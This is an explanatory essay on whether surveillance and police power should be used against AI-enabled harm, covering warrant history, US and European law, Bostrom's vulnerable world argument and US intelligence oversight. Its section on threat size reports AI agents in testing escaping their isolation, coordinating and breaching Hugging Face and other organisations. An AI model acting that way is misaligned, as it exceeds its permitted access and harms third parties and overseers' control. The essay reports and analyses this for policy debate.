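# Government surveillance and police power as a check on AI-enabled harm, and the tension with civil liberties

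## What limits on state power protect, and why AI strains them

States learn of serious crimes and stop them mainly through surveillance and police power. Free societies limit both. Before officers search a house or read someone's papers, they usually need a warrant, a judge's prior permission for a particular search on stated grounds. The spread of capable AI systems has started a dispute about those limits. It concerns AI-enabled harm, which is serious harm that a person or group causes with the help of an AI system, or that an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) causes while acting for someone. Some people argue that AI will give many more people the means to cause mass harm and that police who must wait for a suspect will come too late, so the state should monitor how people build and use AI. Others answer that such monitoring would not work, or that it would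 itself be a serious harm because it would expose the private affairs of millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

"Police power" ordinarily means the state's power to investigate, search, seize and arrest. American constitutional lawyers also use the phrase for the much wider power to regulate for health and safety, which is the basis for building codes and liquor licences. A government worried about AI could send detectives or inspectors, and courts hold the two to different standards.

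### Where the limits came from

In April 1763 the Earl of Halifax, a British Secretary of State, ordered the arrest of whoever had written, printed and published *The North Briton* No. 45, an issue of a political paper that ministers considered a seditious libel. His warrant named no one. The King's messengers went to the house of John Wilkes, a member of Parliament, had a smith open his locked drawers, and carried off his papers in a sack without listing them. Wilkes sued one of the officials. Halifax admitted in court that he had issued the warrant three days before he had any information, according to the trial report of *Wilkes v Wood* on BAILII, a free archive of British and Irish judgments. Chief Justice Pratt told the jury that a warrant of this kind let messengers "search wherever their suspicions may chance to fall". He added that damages could exceed the injury, to punish officials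 and deter them from trying again. The jury awarded Wilkes £1,000.

Lawyers call Halifax's order a general warrant because it names no particular person, place or thing and leaves the choice to the officer. In the more famous case of *Entick v. Carrington* (1765), Halifax's warrant named John Entick, who wrote for an opposition paper called *The Monitor*, but it ordered the messengers to bring all his books and papers. They spent four hours in his house. According to the headnote in the *State Trials*, an old collection of law reports, the lawyers did not argue the question of general warrants, and the chief point was that the state could not lawfully search for and seize the papers of a man accused of seditious libel. In the version in BAILII's *Entick v Carrington & Ors*, the judges said that papers are "often the dearest property a man can have". They objected that Halifax had acted without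 hearing Entick or seeing proof that he was the author, that nobody had made an inventory, and that the messengers could take whatever they liked.

The messengers' lawyers argued, as people still do, that searching for libels might be an evil but letting men who stirred up rebellion escape was a greater one, and that private people had to put up with injuries that prevented "a national calamity". The court also considered the claim that the government did better to seize a libel before publication than after, and answered that "if the Legislature be of that opinion they will make it lawful". This left more room for prevention than the case's reputation suggests. A minister could not give himself the power, however long his predecessors had used it, but the judges left open that Parliament could grant it.

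The court's exact wording is uncertain because England had no official law reports at the time. In *A New Report of Entick v. Carrington (1765)*, Arvind and Burset (2022) published a manuscript based on a barrister's courtroom notes, which they consider more reliable than the two printed versions. The manuscript lacks two of the lines that modern judges quote most, including "If it is law, it will be found in our books", which some judges take to mean that a government has only the powers that the law expressly grants. The shorter printed report does have a similar sentence. Nobody disputes who won or why the warrant was void, but it is less certain how broad a theory of state power the court meant to announce.

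In the American colonies, the grievance was customs enforcement. Officers carried writs of assistance, general warrants that let them enter any house to look for smuggled goods. Each writ stayed in force until six months after the sovereign's death. When George II died in 1760, the authorities needed new writs, and the lawyer James Otis challenged the writs in court. He lost, but colonists kept citing his arguments, according to Justia's *History and Scope of the Amendment*. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which the states ratified in 1791, addresses both grievances. It forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" and warrants without probable cause, meaning facts that make it reasonable to expect evidence of a crime in the place searched. A warrant must also describe the place and the things to be seized. In *Framing the Fourth*, a 2011 article in the *Michigan Law Review*,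 Tracey Maclin and Julia Mirabella argue that the ban on unreasonable searches was also meant in part to curb night searches and forced entry without knocking, according to the summary in Georgetown Law's *Related Citations*.

### The American test

An American judge first asks whether the state carried out a "search." If it didn't, the Fourth Amendment offers no protection, however much the officers learned. For a long time that depended on physical intrusion, but in *Katz v. United States* (1967) the Supreme Court extended the protection to people's privacy as well as their property. Under the third-party doctrine, which the Court developed in the 1970s, the state generally does not carry out a search when it obtains information that people have handed to a bank or a phone company. Taken literally, the doctrine would cover every conversation with a chatbot, since the text sits on a company's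 servers, though the Court began narrowing it in 2018 with phone-location records.

If the state did conduct a search, the judge asks whether it had a warrant. A search without one is unreasonable by default, apart from what the Court calls "well-delineated exceptions". Justia's *Valid Searches and Seizures Without Warrants* notes that these exceptions have been growing in number and breadth. The most important one for AI is the administrative search, an inspection to check that people are following the rules. Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases* describes the cases roughly as follows.

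In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) the Court held that a building inspector needs a warrant if the occupant objects. The inspector can get one on weaker grounds than a detective can, by showing that the premises came up under a general inspection plan. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Court struck down warrantless workplace-safety inspections because the law covered nearly every business in the country and let inspectors choose whom to visit and when. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) it upheld warrantless inspections of mines. That statute covered a single industry, fixed the number of visits (at least four a year for underground mines and two for surface mines), set written standards, and gave an owner who refused entry a hearing in court. The Court also dropped the requirement that an industry have a long history of supervision, which the mine owner's part of the industry in *Dewey*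 lacked, because otherwise new and very hazardous industries would escape regulation.

*New York v. Burger* (1987), about car junkyards, blurred the line between regulatory inspection and criminal investigation. The Court accepted that a state may address a problem such as car theft with both inspections and criminal penalties, even if the inspections turn up evidence of crime. It was stricter in June 2015, when it struck down, by five votes to four, a Los Angeles rule requiring hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand. SCOTUSblog's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) records that the rule failed because hotel owners had no chance to contest a demand before facing punishment. The majority counted only four industries in which the Court had accepted warrantless inspection on grounds of close regulation: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. Hotels did not qualify,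 partly because nothing inherent in running one posed "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Whether training a frontier AI model inherently poses such a risk is an open question, and the answer could affect whether the state may inspect AI companies without a warrant.

American courts have also accepted some searches without individualised suspicion, meaning a reason to suspect the particular person being searched. Railway employees, for instance, must take drug tests after certain accidents. Justia criticises the reasoning, which applied a rule about business premises to urine tests. An exception made for one kind of search may therefore be extended to others.

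### The European test

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds the member states of the Council of Europe, gives everyone a right to respect for "private and family life, his home and his correspondence". Its second paragraph, reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *European Convention on Human Rights*, lets a public authority interfere with that right under certain conditions. The Council of Europe's *Right to respect for private and family life* lists three. The interference must be in accordance with the law, pursue a permitted aim, such as national security, public safety or the prevention of crime, and be necessary in a democratic society for that aim, meaning not excessive, arbitrary or unfair. Lawyers call the last condition proportionality. The European Court of Human Rights applies the same conditions to secret surveillance, but it adds,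 in a judgment archived by GUARDINT, a research project on intelligence oversight, that no single set of principles covers every kind of surveillance.

An American case can end at the first step, with a finding that there was no search. Far fewer cases end that early under Article 8, where most of the argument is about whether the state intruded more than it needed to. Preventing AI-enabled harm would plainly count as a permitted aim, so the dispute at the European Court of Human Rights would be over necessity. Evidence about the size of the threat and whether the monitoring works would therefore matter a great deal.

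The Fourth Amendment and Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights mainly restrain the state. A company that searches its own servers does not violate the Fourth Amendment unless it is acting as the government's agent, and Article 8's second paragraph concerns interference "by a public authority". Contracts and data-protection law may still restrict the company. But an AI developer can often read conversations that the police would need a warrant to demand, and can then decide to report what it finds (a "referral").

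### How large the threat is

The strongest evidence of harm concerns computer intrusions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated one case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Both incidents began in a developer's own testing, not with a criminal customer.

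Developers also publish judgments about when a model becomes dangerous. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, about seven months after it first treated a model as "High". Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) is more hedged about biology. It says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. These are companies' assessments of their own products, and they measure capability rather than the number of attacks.

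The best evidence on the sceptical side is a randomised trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to work through tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models of summer 2025, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. Nobody taught the participants the methods, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

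The trial had only nine successes, too few to measure the effect on the full sequence precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to more than two and a half times it. Some results suggested that AI helped. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, just short of statistical significance, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

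Taken at face value, the trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn novices into virologists. It is weak evidence about 2026 models, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of those. It also provides little evidence about trained people, whom the Mythos 5 finding concerns. We can therefore be fairly confident that AI systems can carry out real intrusions, but quite unsure how much they help an amateur with a pathogen.

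### What the rules assume about suspects

The rules of search developed around people who plan crimes, leave traces and fear prison. Their most basic assumption is that officers can say whom they suspect. Monitoring AI use would usually mean searching a very large group in the hope of finding a suspect. This is difficult because of the base rate, meaning how common the thing sought is among everyone examined. Suppose that 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning an attack, and that a filter catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging only one innocent user in a thousand. It will flag 99 planners and about 100,000 people who have done nothing, so roughly one flag in a thousand is right. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones give a similar result when planners are rare. Somebody then has to read the flagged conversations to tell which users are planning an attack, and this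 is when innocent users lose their privacy.

Monitoring an AI agent can expose its user's private papers. The agent has no privacy rights of its own, because the Fourth Amendment protects "the people" and Article 8 protects "everyone", and under current law neither term covers an agent. But an agent that manages someone's work will have a log full of that person's letters, drafts, accounts and instructions. Entick's counsel asked whether a Secretary of State had a right to see a man's correspondence, his "family concerns, trade and business", and a busy agent's log contains all of these in one place. A monitor could record only what the agent did, such as which computers it contacted, and leave out the text. This would protect much of the user's privacy, but it would miss plans that appear only in the text.

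Traditional policing also assumes that harm comes slowly enough to investigate. The Hugging Face attack ran from 11 to 13 July 2026. The company disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI established only on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). No warrant procedure would have helped during those three days, because nobody knew whom to name. But American law has a model for emergencies. Under *Michigan v. Tyler*, as Justia explains, firefighters may enter a burning building without a warrant and seize evidence in plain view. They need an administrative warrant to return later and look for the cause, and a criminal warrant to search further once they have probable cause to believe it was arson. Similar stages for AI incidents would let the state act quickly at first and require a judge's approval as the emergency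 passed. Biology strains the assumption of slow harm much less. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people had 39 sessions of four hours each and had to request physical materials, and about 19 in 20 still failed to complete the core sequence. The process is slow, and someone could notice it at several points outside the chat window.

Limits on state power also assume that the threat of prison deters most people. That threat cannot deter software, and it does nothing about an intrusion that no human intended. Suicide attackers had already weakened this assumption before AI, and several states responded with preventive policing, which means monitoring and intervening to stop a crime before it happens. With AI there is usually still someone to hold responsible, such as the person who gave the agent its task or the company that ran a careless test. Fines and lawsuits can deter a company quite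 well, but they do less against a user whom nobody can identify or who does not expect to survive.

The last assumption is that only a few people can cause mass harm, so a society can tolerate missing some criminals. This assumption matters most to Bostrom's argument for preventive policing, and there is the least evidence about it. If the pooled estimate from the biology trial is about right, AI in 2025 made a small group of capable novices somewhat larger. A model that raised the success rate from 5% to 50% would make that group much larger, and no trial can rule that out for models that do not yet exist. More trials will not settle how much liberty to give up now to guard against that possibility, which is partly a question of values.

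### Developers, users and hardware

People who call for "monitoring AI" may mean any of several different things, and evidence for one is often used to argue for another.

A state can monitor what developers' models can do, how securely developers keep them, and how they run their tests. This means inspecting companies, which have weaker privacy claims than people at home, and inspectors can do much of it without reading any customer's conversations. *Dewey* would offer a legal route in the United States if Congress wrote a statute for one hazardous industry with fixed standards, regular visits, and a chance to object in court. *Patel* is the main obstacle, since the Court there insisted that the exception was narrow. The July intrusions support this kind of monitoring but give little reason to read the public's chats, because no member of the public was involved.

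Monitoring users means examining their chats and agent logs. It could catch someone planning an attack with an ordinary commercial product, whom an inspector at the developer's office would probably miss. It also comes closest to what Halifax's messengers did in 1762 and 1763, and the base-rate problem fully applies to it. Companies already have access, so the practical questions are mostly what they may look for, what they must report, and when the police may request the records. This monitoring does not reach anyone who downloads a published model and runs it at home.

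The remaining target is computing hardware, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that hold them. The chips supply the processing power, or compute, that AI systems need for training and use, and large amounts of it are hard to hide. A register of who owns the chips, or rents them in bulk, would reveal very little about what any individual has written. It could help the state find a large undeclared training run, but it would be nearly useless against a person who needs to use an existing model for only a few hours. If the state also asked cloud companies to find out what each customer intended to do with the chips, as know-your-customer rules often require, hardware monitoring would start to become monitoring of users.

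## Bostrom's argument for preventive policing

The best-known argument for watching everyone in order to stop a few is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The article is about technology in general, and AI appears in it mostly as a surveillance tool. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball so far by luck, because its technology policy has not been especially careful or wise.

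Bostrom's main example is an alternative history called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Scientists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard could not have explained the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, some of the banned physicists would have guessed the reason. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, states might have confiscated glass, raided homes and executed people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials after a few cities had been destroyed.

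Set out in steps, his case for surveillance is as follows.

1. If people go on inventing things, they may discover a way of causing mass destruction that is cheap, easy and open to almost anyone.
2. Among billions of people, a few would use it even at the cost of their own lives.
3. No state today can watch its population closely enough to stop nearly all of them in advance.
4. Secrecy, control of materials, deterrence and persuasion would fail against at least some inventions of this kind.
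5. States would then have to intercept almost anyone who began preparing an attack, and that may require constant surveillance of everybody.
6. Such a system takes years to build, while the warning might be as short as hours or days, so states would need to have the capacity beforehand.
7. There is therefore a reason to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing now, and its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the world is vulnerable in this way.

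Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited capacity for preventive policing, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people and governments have a wide range of motives. A few of them, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

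A technology creates a "Type-1 vulnerability" if it is so destructive and so easy to use that, under those conditions, the apocalyptic residual would very probably devastate civilisation. A more destructive technology can meet this definition even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead use that year to make a germ that killed billions from a single release, one success would be enough, and Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years. He points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

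### Why ordinary controls might fail

Governments have kept nuclear weapons away from terrorists largely by controlling uranium and plutonium. Bostrom agrees that this kind of control works well for some threats. It fails when the ingredients are already everywhere, like glass and batteries, or when too many industries need them. Keeping a discovery secret fails because other scientists will eventually make it too.

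Even the certainty of being caught afterwards would not deter the apocalyptic residual, so a government would gain little from merely getting better at solving crimes.

Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would need to devastate civilisation, and the answer could vary over several powers of ten. Halving the number of attackers reduces it by only about 0.3 of a power of ten (the base-10 logarithm of 2). If the uncertainty covers three powers of ten, halving averts the disaster in about one case in ten, and if it covers six, in about one case in twenty.

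He also rejects a general halt to technological development, which he considers unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be a catastrophe. He does favour slowing particularly dangerous research and speeding up protective research. This could delay the danger, but it would not help for long if defending against some weapon remained much harder than attacking with it.

### The freedom tag

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what sufficient surveillance might look like. In this scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies the wearer's activity, hand movements and nearby objects in real time.

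If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, and can also send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Someone who ignores repeated warnings to stop a forbidden activity may face arrest. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, including most buildings and vehicles. Encryption would not protect anyone's messages, because the cameras would capture the screen and the keyboard.

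Bostrom includes some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and the system can hide faces and name tags until an investigation needs them. Software and human overseers monitor the officers for abuse. In a note, he suggests that the system could also send an anonymised clip to a jury of 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities would receive the full version only if at least ten of them voted to investigate. He says he chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of the full range of uses such a system could have.

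These protections mostly limit what officers see and what they do with it. None requires individualised suspicion before recording starts. In that respect the tag goes further than Halifax's general warrants, under which the messengers still had to choose which house to search.

### How many attackers, and at what cost

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" of people who would destroy civilization if they could and cannot be deterred. At exactly one in a million, a world of 8 billion people would contain 8,000 of them, and a policing system that stopped 99.9% would miss eight.

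If each of the eight destroyed a city, tens of millions of people might die, but civilisation would survive by Bostrom's definition. If each could release a germ that killed billions, the system would have failed completely. For a 90% chance of stopping all 8,000, it could miss no more than about one attempt in 76,000, assuming the attempts were independent. It would have to sustain that success rate of about 99.9987% as new attackers replaced the old. The panopticon therefore works best against the less extreme version of the threat, and stopping the attacks in Bostrom's most frightening example would require a reliability that no police force has ever approached.

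Bostrom predicts that after the destruction of several great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. Keeping the number that low would require a filter that wrongly picked out only one innocent person in 10,000.

Bostrom writes that if monitoring one person for a year cost about US$140, everyone in the world could be monitored for less than 1% of world output. In 2019, when the article appeared, the world had about 7.7 billion people and produced roughly $88 trillion at market exchange rates, so the cost would have been about 1.2% of output. Measured at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, output was around $135 trillion and the share about 0.8%. By 2025, growth and inflation had raised output at market exchange rates to around $115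 trillion, which lowered the share to almost exactly 1%.

His claim was therefore true in 2019 only at purchasing power parity, but is now about right at market exchange rates too. Market rates seem the better measure for cameras and chips, which cost much the same everywhere, while purchasing power parity suits local officers' wages. On either measure, a rich country could afford the tag at that price. But the price is only a supposition, and the cost depends heavily on how often the software makes mistakes. If each wearer set off one false alarm a year and an officer took ten minutes to check it, the world would need about 670,000 full-time officers. At one false alarm a day, it would need more than 240 million, and they would use up the entire $1.12 trillion if each cost about $4,600 a year.

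### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom offers a *pro tanto* reason for preventive policing, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He gives no overall verdict, although newspapers and critics have often presented the panopticon as his recommendation. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He writes that he will say "almost nothing about the potential downsides" of surveillance because people already know them well, and he warns readers not to conclude that the downsides are weak.

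He also suggests starting with partial measures. Governments could run background checks on staff in certain laboratories, license amateur biologists, and track key equipment. They could also limit made-to-order DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies, so that fewer people own the machines. These measures would burden particular activities, and most people would never notice them.

The misreading is still understandable. In the article's summary, Bostrom writes that a *general* capacity to handle inventions of this type would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some cases before the invention appears. He warns that targeted measures cover only some scenarios and may be temporary. He also writes that if one malicious act could start a pandemic that killed billions, no state could be allowed to opt out. A country that refused because its constitution protected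 privacy would be "a delinquent member of the international community", comparable to a failed state that shelters pirates. In that scenario, other governments would object if the United States refused on Fourth Amendment grounds.

### Objections and replies

Very few people want to kill millions of strangers, and those who do are often not very competent. Bostrom compares the motives of people who might use easy nukes with those of malicious hackers, who act from greed, ideology or curiosity, but he agrees that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon. He replies that a tiny fraction of a huge population is enough, and that an easy technology makes competence unimportant. His reply is sound if such a technology exists, but sceptics doubt that it does, and "one in a million" is an assumption rather than a measurement. Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that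 technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned about relying too heavily on governance.

Others would rather build defences. Vaccines, better masks and air filters could make a pathogen much less deadly without anyone reading private messages, and they would also work against natural epidemics. Bostrom supports this work, and his definition allows for it, since a vulnerability closes once people can afford adequate protection. The disagreement is about timing and coverage. A defence may have to work everywhere and all the time to stop an attacker who needs to succeed only once, and somebody must manufacture and distribute it after the threat appears. Still, a future dictator could not use air filters to control people, as he could a surveillance system. That is a strong reason to fund defences first, even for people who accept the rest of Bostrom's argument.

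The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks Bostrom gives up too soon on steering technology. He proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, which would show where the black balls lie so that researchers could leave them in the urn. He argues that a good mechanic has a working picture of how a car's parts fit together, even if the driver has no idea why it has stopped. But mechanics have repaired many similar cars, and nobody has seen a finished technological civilisation, which weakens the comparison. The map might also be dangerous. Bostrom notes that research into risks can increase them by producing harmful information, and a map of the easiest routes to mass destruction would be an example. A rough map showing which fields need more caution seems more feasible and safer.

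Ćirković also argues that surveillance could create the people it is meant to catch. He names this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who watches Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. If so, more surveillance could lead to more repression, then to more would-be destroyers, and so to demands for still more surveillance. He draws on the novel and on general scholarship about totalitarian societies, and does not estimate the size of the effect.

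Bostrom's arithmetic gives a partial answer. If halving the residual lowers the risk by only 5% or 10%, doubling it should raise the risk by a similar amount. A tenfold increase would be more serious, and radicalised people might be harder to catch. Ćirković offers his proposals as additions to Bostrom's and accepts that something like the panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky enough world.

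A graver objection is that the system could make tyranny permanent. Past dictatorships have fallen partly because people could meet, plan and act before the police found out. A state that could stop 99.9% of bombers could stop about the same share of dissidents. Bostrom says his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, but the cameras would be just as effective against any other act.

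He has several replies. States could build the system and leave most of its powers unused until an emergency, although he concedes that this "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to activate it. Engineers could design the system to require permission from several independent bodies before operating and to show each official only the information they need. A careful project begun in calm times might also pre-empt a worse one begun in a panic. And even if surveillance did raise the risk of totalitarianism, he thinks the added risk might be worth accepting.

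Of these, the claim about calm times is the least convincing. Governments often legislate badly after an attack, but a government in a panic could also take over a system built carefully in calm times, and would then not need to spend years building its own. The problem with the last reply is that it is hard to refute, because it depends on the probabilities of a black ball and of a lasting dictatorship, which nobody knows. A permanent dictatorship with this much control might well meet Bostrom's own standard for devastation. He mentions in a note that an AI police force able to suppress any resistance could free a ruler to kill much of the population, though he adds that such a ruler might have less reason to do so.

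Even without a dictator, a surveillance state could be captured by a political faction, a corrupt agency or a foreign intelligence service, and the people most eager to capture it would include those it was supposed to stop. Bostrom acknowledges this danger for a world government, which he describes as a possible "single point of failure". *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes the researcher Feldstein's finding that even democracies with strong oversight "frequently fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programs".

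Splitting control among independent bodies is the best safeguard against capture, but it slows the response. An officer who sees someone preparing a weapon may have only minutes to act. If several institutions must approve the intervention first, the system may be too slow for the emergency that justified it. If they can approve it afterwards, whoever controls the officers can act alone. States might instead let officers intervene at once in a few precisely defined cases and require outside consent for everything else. That would protect liberty only as long as nobody could quietly add more cases.

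### Which AI harms fit

AI is most relevant to Bostrom's argument as a source of dangerous skill. Michael Nielsen (2025) makes this connection directly in *ASI existential risk*, arguing that the main danger from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is the power it confers and the barriers it lowers, whether or not it escapes human control. Accelerated science could uncover what he calls "recipes for ruin", such as engineered pathogens. An AI system that could guide almost any buyer through making a pandemic germ would create a Type-1 vulnerability if the materials were easy to get and defences were poor. The evidence so far, which covers models from mid-2025, does not show that novices can make such a germ with AI help. As long as they need made-to-order DNA or specialised equipment, governments can monitor a few suppliers instead of everyone.

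Cyberattacks fit Bostrom's argument less well. AI could make them very easy, and many moderately harmful attacks can count as Type-1, but only if together they kill more than a billion people or halve world output for over a decade. Defenders can also repair software and restore it from copies, which they can't do with a destroyed city. An AI-assisted attack on a hospital or a power grid could be a terrible crime without supporting the case for watching the whole population.

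Bostrom cites the race to build superintelligent machines as a possible example of a different category, "Type-2a", which covers technologies that give powerful actors an incentive to do something devastating. A leading company may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to a more reckless rival. Tagging ordinary citizens would not address this. The remedy would be agreements that states or companies could enforce on one another, and Bostrom thinks stronger domestic surveillance might make conflict between states worse.

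Bostrom uses "Type-2b" for damage that builds up from many small acts, as greenhouse gas emissions do. Floods of AI-generated fraud or propaganda resemble this, though they would rarely be bad enough to meet his definition. Because the harm accumulates, the law can usually punish people afterwards, and it matters little if a few escape.

An AI agent that does damage nobody intended, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face, fits none of these categories neatly. The damage would be "Type-0", Bostrom's label for accidents with a hidden cause, if it were catastrophic and came from bad luck after even well-coordinated developers had judged the technology worth the risk. A camera around a person's neck would miss the agent's activity, which happens on servers. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) raises the possibility of "policing agents", AI systems that would monitor other AI systems in real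 time and intervene when their behaviour crossed a set risk threshold. It also warns that harmful behaviour is difficult to define in such opaque systems, and that people could abuse the policing agents as a new form of surveillance.

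## US intelligence surveillance from the Church Committee to the lapse of Section 702

Bostrom concedes that surveillance powers held in reserve are risky even if nobody intends to abuse them. American intelligence agencies have held such powers since the 1940s. Several times since then, someone has exposed how the agencies used them, and Congress has rewritten the law. There is now a fair amount of evidence about which kinds of monitoring help stop attacks and which limits officials obey.

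### The Church Committee and the secret court

In January 1975, a few weeks after *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans at home, the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho, to investigate the intelligence agencies. In its final report, published in April 1976, the committee found that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters between 1953 and 1973. The National Security Agency (NSA), whose job is to intercept foreign communications, had obtained millions of private telegrams from three telegraph companies under a secret arrangement that lasted about thirty years. The FBI had more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files at its headquarters and at one point kept a list of at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency. Its agents bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and sent him a recording with an anonymous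 letter, which he took as a suggestion that he kill himself.

Some of these investigations began with a question that a government might reasonably ask but continued indefinitely. The FBI investigated the NAACP, a leading civil rights organisation, for over 25 years to find out whether Communists influenced it, although a report in the first year had said that the group tended to steer clear of them. The committee also cited an estimate by Congress's auditors that, of 17,528 FBI domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974, 1.3% led to a conviction. In only about 2% did the FBI learn of any activity, legal or illegal, before it happened, although such advance knowledge is the main purpose of preventive surveillance.

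No judge had approved the mail opening, the telegram collection or the bugging of King. In 1972 the Supreme Court had ruled that the government needs a warrant to wiretap domestic groups on national security grounds, but it did not set a rule for agents of foreign powers. Congress set one in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which created a special court for these cases.

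The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a FISA order starts with an application approved by the Attorney General. A judge, who hears only from the government, must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, such as a spy or a member of a terrorist group, and is using the phone line or account to be monitored. A FISA order depends mainly on this link to a foreign power, whereas an ordinary warrant requires reason to expect evidence of a crime. The target usually never learns of the order unless prosecutors use the results in court.

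Between 1979 and 2012 the FISA court refused 11 of about 33,900 applications, so critics call it a rubber stamp. The figure leaves out applications that judges sent back for changes. The court's presiding judge told the Senate in 2013 that judges had required substantial changes in 24.4% of cases over one three-month period. Even so, a court that hears only one side depends heavily on what that side tells it, and this weakness became more serious when the government started asking for approval of whole programmes.

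### Everyone's telephone records

In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to gather Americans' telephone records without asking the FISA court. In 2006 the government moved the programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI demand "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation. The court accepted in secret that practically all call records were relevant, because the terrorists' calls were somewhere among them. This was bulk collection, in which the state gathers records about many people, most of them under no suspicion, to search later.

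Phone companies sent the NSA daily lists of which number had called which, when, and for how long. The lists contained no names and no conversations, and the NSA kept them for five years. To search them, an analyst needed a "seed" number that one of 22 officials reasonably suspected of a link to a terrorist group. The analyst could then see the numbers in contact with the seed, the numbers in contact with those, and the numbers one step further out. If each number has 75 new contacts, the third step alone reaches 75 × 75 × 75 numbers, or about 420,000. The NSA used roughly 300 seeds in 2012, so its searches could have covered more than 120 million numbers that year if the seeds' results did not overlap.

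The public learned of the programme in June 2013 from documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave to journalists. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member federal agency with access to classified files, reported that it had not found one case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made "a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. The Board also concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorise the programme.

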